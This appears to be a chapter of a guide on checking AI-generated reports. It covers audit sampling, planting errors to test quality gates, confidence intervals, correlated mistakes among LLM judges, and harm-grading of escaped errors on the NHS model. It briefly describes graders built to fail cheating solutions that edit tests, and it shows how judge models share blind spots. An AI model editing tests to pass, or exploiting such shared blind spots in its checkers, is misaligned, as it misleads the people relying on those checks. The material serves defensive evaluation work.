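The reviewers must check some of the supposedly safe sections too. No correction can account for errors in sections that had no chance of selection, and the misleading sentence about outages could easily be in one of them. Even if the reviewers found no errors in the 500 other sections, the error rate among the supposedly safe sections could be as high as 0.6%, or 54 errors in 9,000 sections.

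Developers with access to a model's internal activity can also choose what to sample while the model is still writing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, interrupt the model and take more samples from the unfinished texts that seem most likely to end in a rare, severe failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than from plain random sampling on safety-related tasks. An organisation that only buys finished drafts could not use this method, but it can choose which sections to read.

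### Planting errors to test the gates

A team can find out what a gate misses by planting known errors, as Ghafouri did once for her clinical study. An organisation should repeat this test regularly, because a gate that used to work may fail after somebody changes a model, a template or a database.

Vrdoljak and colleagues build such a test into their graders. They cannot finish building a task unless its grader gives full marks to the engineer's own solution and zero to both the unchanged program and a change that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the 100 tasks also have trickier cases, often of more than one kind. Thirty-five have alternative correct solutions that must pass, 30 have cheating solutions that must fail, such as ones that edit the tests, and 42 have lazy solutions that must score low.

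A gate for procurement reports could have to pass a similar set of tests before each new version goes into use:

- A correct report must pass.
- A correct report that gives B's price as £2,098,000 instead of £2.1m must also pass.
- A report with the wrong price must fail.
- A report with every field filled in but no real content must fail.

These few cases show whether the gate works. Measuring its recall takes many more planted errors, with enough at each severity level to give a separate result. They should include omissions and misleading truths as well as false statements, since a gate may catch one kind and miss another. The best source is real errors that got through in the past, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. The team needs a record of what it planted so that no planted error reaches a reader.

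Suppose the gate catches 38 of 40 planted critical errors, a recall of 95%. With so few errors, the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, gives a range from the number caught, *x*, the number planted, *n*, and a constant, *z*, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (*x* + *z*²/2) ÷ (*n* + *z*²) = (38 + 1.92) ÷ (40 + 3.84) = 0.9106

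margin = *z* × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4) ÷ (*n* + *z*²) = 1.96 × √(1.9 + 0.96) ÷ 43.84 = 0.0756

The interval runs from 0.835 to 0.986, so the gate may be missing as few as one critical error in 70 or as many as one in six. Even if it had caught all 40 critical errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

#### Auditing what the gate passed

Planted errors can only test for problems that somebody thought of. To find other problems, reviewers need to read a random sample of the documents that passed the gate, without knowing which checks each one went through.

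Suppose the gate stops 200 reports with real critical errors in a year and passes 5,000 reports. Auditors read 300 of those 5,000 and find critical errors in three, or 1%. About 50 of the reports that passed would then contain a critical error, which gives an estimate of the gate's recall on real work:

recall = 200 ÷ (200 + 50) = 80%

The Wilson interval for the rate of bad reports among those passed is 0.34% to 2.9%, or 17 to 145 reports, which puts recall between 58% and 92%. The auditors may also miss errors, so the true recall could be lower.

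If the same gate caught 95% of the planted errors, the gap between 95% and 80% would be a reason to look at the three reports from the audit, because they may contain a kind of error that the planted set lacks.

### Whether a second gate helps

If one gate misses 10% of critical errors, adding another that also misses 10% seems to leave only 1%:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

That is correct only if the misses are independent, so that an error that gets past one gate is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Two gates that miss exactly the same errors would still let through 10%. In general, for two gates that each miss a share *m*, with a correlation ρ between their misses:

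share that both miss = *m*² + ρ × *m* × (1 − *m*)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the mistakes of LLM judges are correlated. The judges had to choose the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers also tested five small open-weight models, each with two styles of instruction, as ten judges. The table applies both correlations to two gates that each miss 10%:

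| Correlation between misses | Errors that both gates miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% |
| 0.21 (average for the ten open-weight judges) | 2.9% |
| 0.56 (average for the three leading models) | 6.0% |
| 1 (identical misses) | 10.0% |

If the two gates' misses have a correlation of 0.56, adding the second gate reduces missed errors from 10% to 6%. That is worthwhile, but far from the 1% expected if the misses were independent. The correlation could be different for hallucinations, because choosing between two responses is a different task from checking a document.

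Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested models on a task closer to a grounding check. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence supported another, contradicted it or left it open. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 90.9% of the time.

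Kohli converts the average correlation, 0.391, into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The nine judges together were barely more accurate than the best one alone (72.0% against 71.8%). Some of their shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of it.

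#### Models that share mistakes with the writer

A gate also fails if the judge makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the draft. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

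When the researchers used one model to grade another's answers, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself. It accepted their wrong answers whenever it would have made the same mistake. Using a judge from a different company than the drafting model is therefore a sensible precaution, but it is not enough to make the two independent.

#### Choosing and testing a second gate

The most promising second gate works differently from the first. In Ghafouri's study, a rule-based checker caught many of the faults that the judges missed. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading language models and those of small open-weight ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and a panel that combined both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

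How a team combines the verdicts matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. For critical errors, these results support holding a document when any one judge objects instead of waiting for a majority. This rule produces more false alarms, and it might still miss errors on the 1.6% of questions that every model got wrong.

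The team should plant errors in the organisation's own documents, run both gates on them, and count the errors that both miss, because no published correlation can replace this test. If each gate misses 4 of 40 errors, independent gates would share 0.4 misses on average. Three shared misses would be strong evidence that the gates have the same weakness.

Counting shared misses is also safer than relying on an average correlation. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on pairs where a group of judges with the same bias already favoured the other response. The correlation among the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the judges looked more independent even though their majority decisions had become less reliable.

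### Recording escaped errors and what they did

Some errors will still reach readers, and the organisation can then see what effects they had, which nobody knew before release. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* sets out a procedure for hospitals that other organisations can adapt. NHS England oversees the health service in England, and health service staff use the guidance to record incidents in a national database.

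Staff grade the actual harm to the patient, using the best information they have at the time, and do not speculate about what might have happened. Physical harm has five levels, from none to fatal. If they get new information, staff can change the grade and should explain why in the record. For example, they can lower a grade of "fatal" if a review finds that the patient probably died of natural causes. They record separately how much the incident contributed to the outcome.

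A near miss goes into the database as an incident with no harm, along with a description of how somebody noticed it in time. This practice is worth copying, because a team can learn as much about its gates from a price error that a reader happens to spot as from one that costs £500,000.

The guidance also warns staff not to infer the level of harm from the type of injury. Two pressure ulcers of the same category can have different harm grades if one is on the heel and will affect the patient's ability to walk. Several ulcers count as one incident if they have the same cause, and separately otherwise. By the same logic, thirty wrong amounts from one misread currency would count as one escaped error.

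A record for AI-generated documents needs the original severity grade as well, since a harmless outcome may be due to luck. NHS England's earlier *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019) allowed hospitals to keep their risk grades in a separate field from the actual harm. It helps to use different words in the two fields, for instance "critical, major, minor" for what an error could do and "serious, some, none" for what it did.

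#### Revising the scale

The two fields show where the severity scale may be wrong. The entries below are hypothetical:

| Escaped error | Severity grade | Actual consequence | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's price is £1.2m instead of £2.1m | Critical | None, because a buyer noticed before signing | Keep the grade and repair the number check |
| "No outages in 2025" covers one month at most | Major | Some: B's service failed and staff were paid a day late | Keep the grade and give the LLM judge B's launch date |
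| A real study does not support the background claim | Minor | Serious: the finance team relied on the claim to close an office | Add that decision to the scale and make similar errors critical |

The last error was rated minor only because nobody expected a reader to base a decision on the background passage. One such case justifies changing the scale if it could happen again. The team should first check that the error contributed to the outcome, since the company might have closed the office anyway.

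A harmless outcome is much weaker evidence for lowering a grade. Even if ten critical errors in a row did no harm, the chance that the next one will could be as high as 26%, by the same reasoning that applies to clean samples. The team should lower the grade only if it can explain why the harm will not happen, for instance because the reader now always checks the price against a signed quotation.

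Every change to the scale needs a date and a version number, because it can alter the figures even when the drafts stay the same. If missing penalties move from major to critical, the number of critical errors will rise immediately. NHS England rewrote its descriptions of physical harm to make them clearer but did not intend to move the thresholds between levels. When an organisation has to move a threshold, it should regrade a sample of old errors on the new scale so that it can compare the periods before and after.

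The corrected example then goes into the anchor examples, and a copy of the original error goes into the planted tests. The next version of the gate must catch that error before it goes into use.
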